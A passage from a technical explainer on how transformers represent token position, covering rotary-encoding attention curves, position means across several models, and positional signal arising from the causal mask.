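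In the first layer, the cause differs between the models. Qwen2.5 adds a trained bias to each query and key, and the bias is so large that it outweighs the differences between words. In a head where both biases dominate, one can compute the curve directly from them. Gemma and Llama 3 have no such biases, but their token vectors share a common direction that the query and key weights pick out. For these models, one can compute the curve by passing the average normalised token vector through W_Q and W_K, again without running any text. In later layers, one has to compute the mean from activations.

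*TriAttention* (2026), a method for saving memory in long texts, uses the mean curve on a larger scale. On Qwen3-8B, it compares the curve with the real scores of all 1,152 heads in a text of about 10,000 tokens. The correlation is 0.72 for the first head of the first layer, and the average over heads is above 0.5 in this model and two others. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance, so the curve is useful but far from exact. The comparison also uses only distances that are powers of two, which gives at most 14 points in such a text, half of them below 100.

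Averaging the queries can hide a strongly positional head. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which all keys point in one direction and the angle of each query encodes the position to attend to. If half of the queries at some frequency point one way and half point the opposite way, their mean is zero and the curve is flat, even though each query strongly favors certain positions. Dividing the length of the mean query by the mean length of the queries reveals this cancellation. A ratio near 1 supports the curve, while a ratio near 0 means that each group of tokens needs its own curve.

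Changing the frequencies of a trained model tests whether attention follows the curve. If we halve both frequencies in the two-frequency head without changing its phases, the peak moves from one token back to two tokens back, and its lead over the neighbouring tokens falls from 1.86 to 0.5. Wu and colleagues tested a two-layer model that had learned to retrieve a label from the middle of a list of eight pairs. On a list of sixteen, the model kept attending at the old distance from the end. When they halved the frequencies, its attention moved towards the middle of the longer list. They had not changed any weights, so the distance the head attended to must have depended on the rotation.

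### Position means as a substitute for P

Rotary encoding changes only the queries and keys. *RoVE* (2026) notes that the value and output weights remain one fixed matrix at every distance. Nothing adds position information directly to the activations, but they still come to contain it. In any transformer, this information is visible in the position means, which are the average activation at each position minus the overall average.

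Song and Zhong compared four models on web text, using 6,400 samples and averaging over layers. The third column gives the estimated number of directions that the position means occupy. The last column gives the ratio of these means' largest singular value to that of all the centred activations, so a value of 1 would mean that position accounts for all of the strongest direction.

| Model | Position method | Estimated rank | Relative size |
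|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 |

The position means occupy about ten directions in every model, but they are much smaller in models that don't add position vectors at the input. The size column is more informative because curves that change slowly with position tend to have low rank for general mathematical reasons, so similar ranks don't show that the models represent position in the same way.

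Unlike P, these means depend on the text. For Llama 2, the relative size was 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on computer code. Part of any such pattern can come from the texts themselves, for instance when many samples begin with a title or a list of imports. Random tokens remove that possibility because they make the average token the same at every position. Song and Zhong ran this control on BLOOM, and 95.6% of the similarity matrix still came from the ten lowest frequencies, so the smoothness must come from the model.

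### Position from the mask alone

The causal mask can supply position without any encoding, as it appears to do in Haviv and colleagues' next-word model. As in GPT-2, a head that attends evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/(i + 1) at position i. If every text opens with a start marker whose value vector is u, and the other tokens have an average value of v, the head's average output is

v + (u − v)/(i + 1)

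At position 1 the output is halfway between u and v, at position 9 it is a tenth of the way from v to u, and at position 99 it is a hundredth of the way. The position means therefore lie on a straight line and get closer together at later positions, though later layers can bend the line into a curve.

Even without a marker, the outputs at nearby positions are similar because they average nearly the same tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* describes this effect. If the values are independent random vectors with mean zero, the averages of the first m and the first n tokens have an expected cosine similarity of about √(m/n), for m smaller than n. This is about 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.995 for positions 100 and 101. Because the similarity depends on the ratio of the two positions, its heat map would have a band of high similarity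 that widens towards later positions, instead of constant diagonals.

Position means don't show this second effect at first. Across many texts, the random averages cancel at every position, although their typical length shrinks at later positions. Normalisation or a feed-forward step can then turn this change in length into a change in the mean. Flat position means in an early layer therefore don't prove that the layer has no position information.

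The mask provides less positional information than these examples suggest. If a text repeats one word and has no distinct marker, the activations are the same at every position, as they are in a model with only relative biases. Barbero and colleagues use repetition to prove that no head without a positional encoding can attend to the previous token in every text. But GPT-2's previous-token heads also fail on repeated words, so a head without an encoding could fail on such texts and still work on ordinary ones.

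*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the causal mask biases the model toward early tokens and that the bias grows with depth. For example, with two layers of even attention and no residual connections, the first of ten tokens supplies 29% of the tenth token's output and the tenth itself supplies only 1%, because every average that the second layer combines includes the first token.

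No weight stores any of this. The mask is a rule in the model's code, the same before and after training. Its effect on a given activation depends on the value weights, the attention pattern and the text, so one has to run the model to see it. Position 0 is a partial exception because it attends only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, the activation at position 0 in each layer is a fixed vector that can be computed from the weights alone.

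*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) estimates how much of the absolute position in a trained model comes from the mask by removing the mask, without retraining, and measuring what remains. If a measure of absolute position fell from 0.40 to 0.10, for example, the mask's share would be 75%, and the remaining 25% would come from the activations used to compute queries and keys. The split is approximate, because removing the mask also changes the activations the model computes from the same text. Switching off the rotations gave nearly the same shares as scrambling them in every model tested, which suggests that this effect is small.
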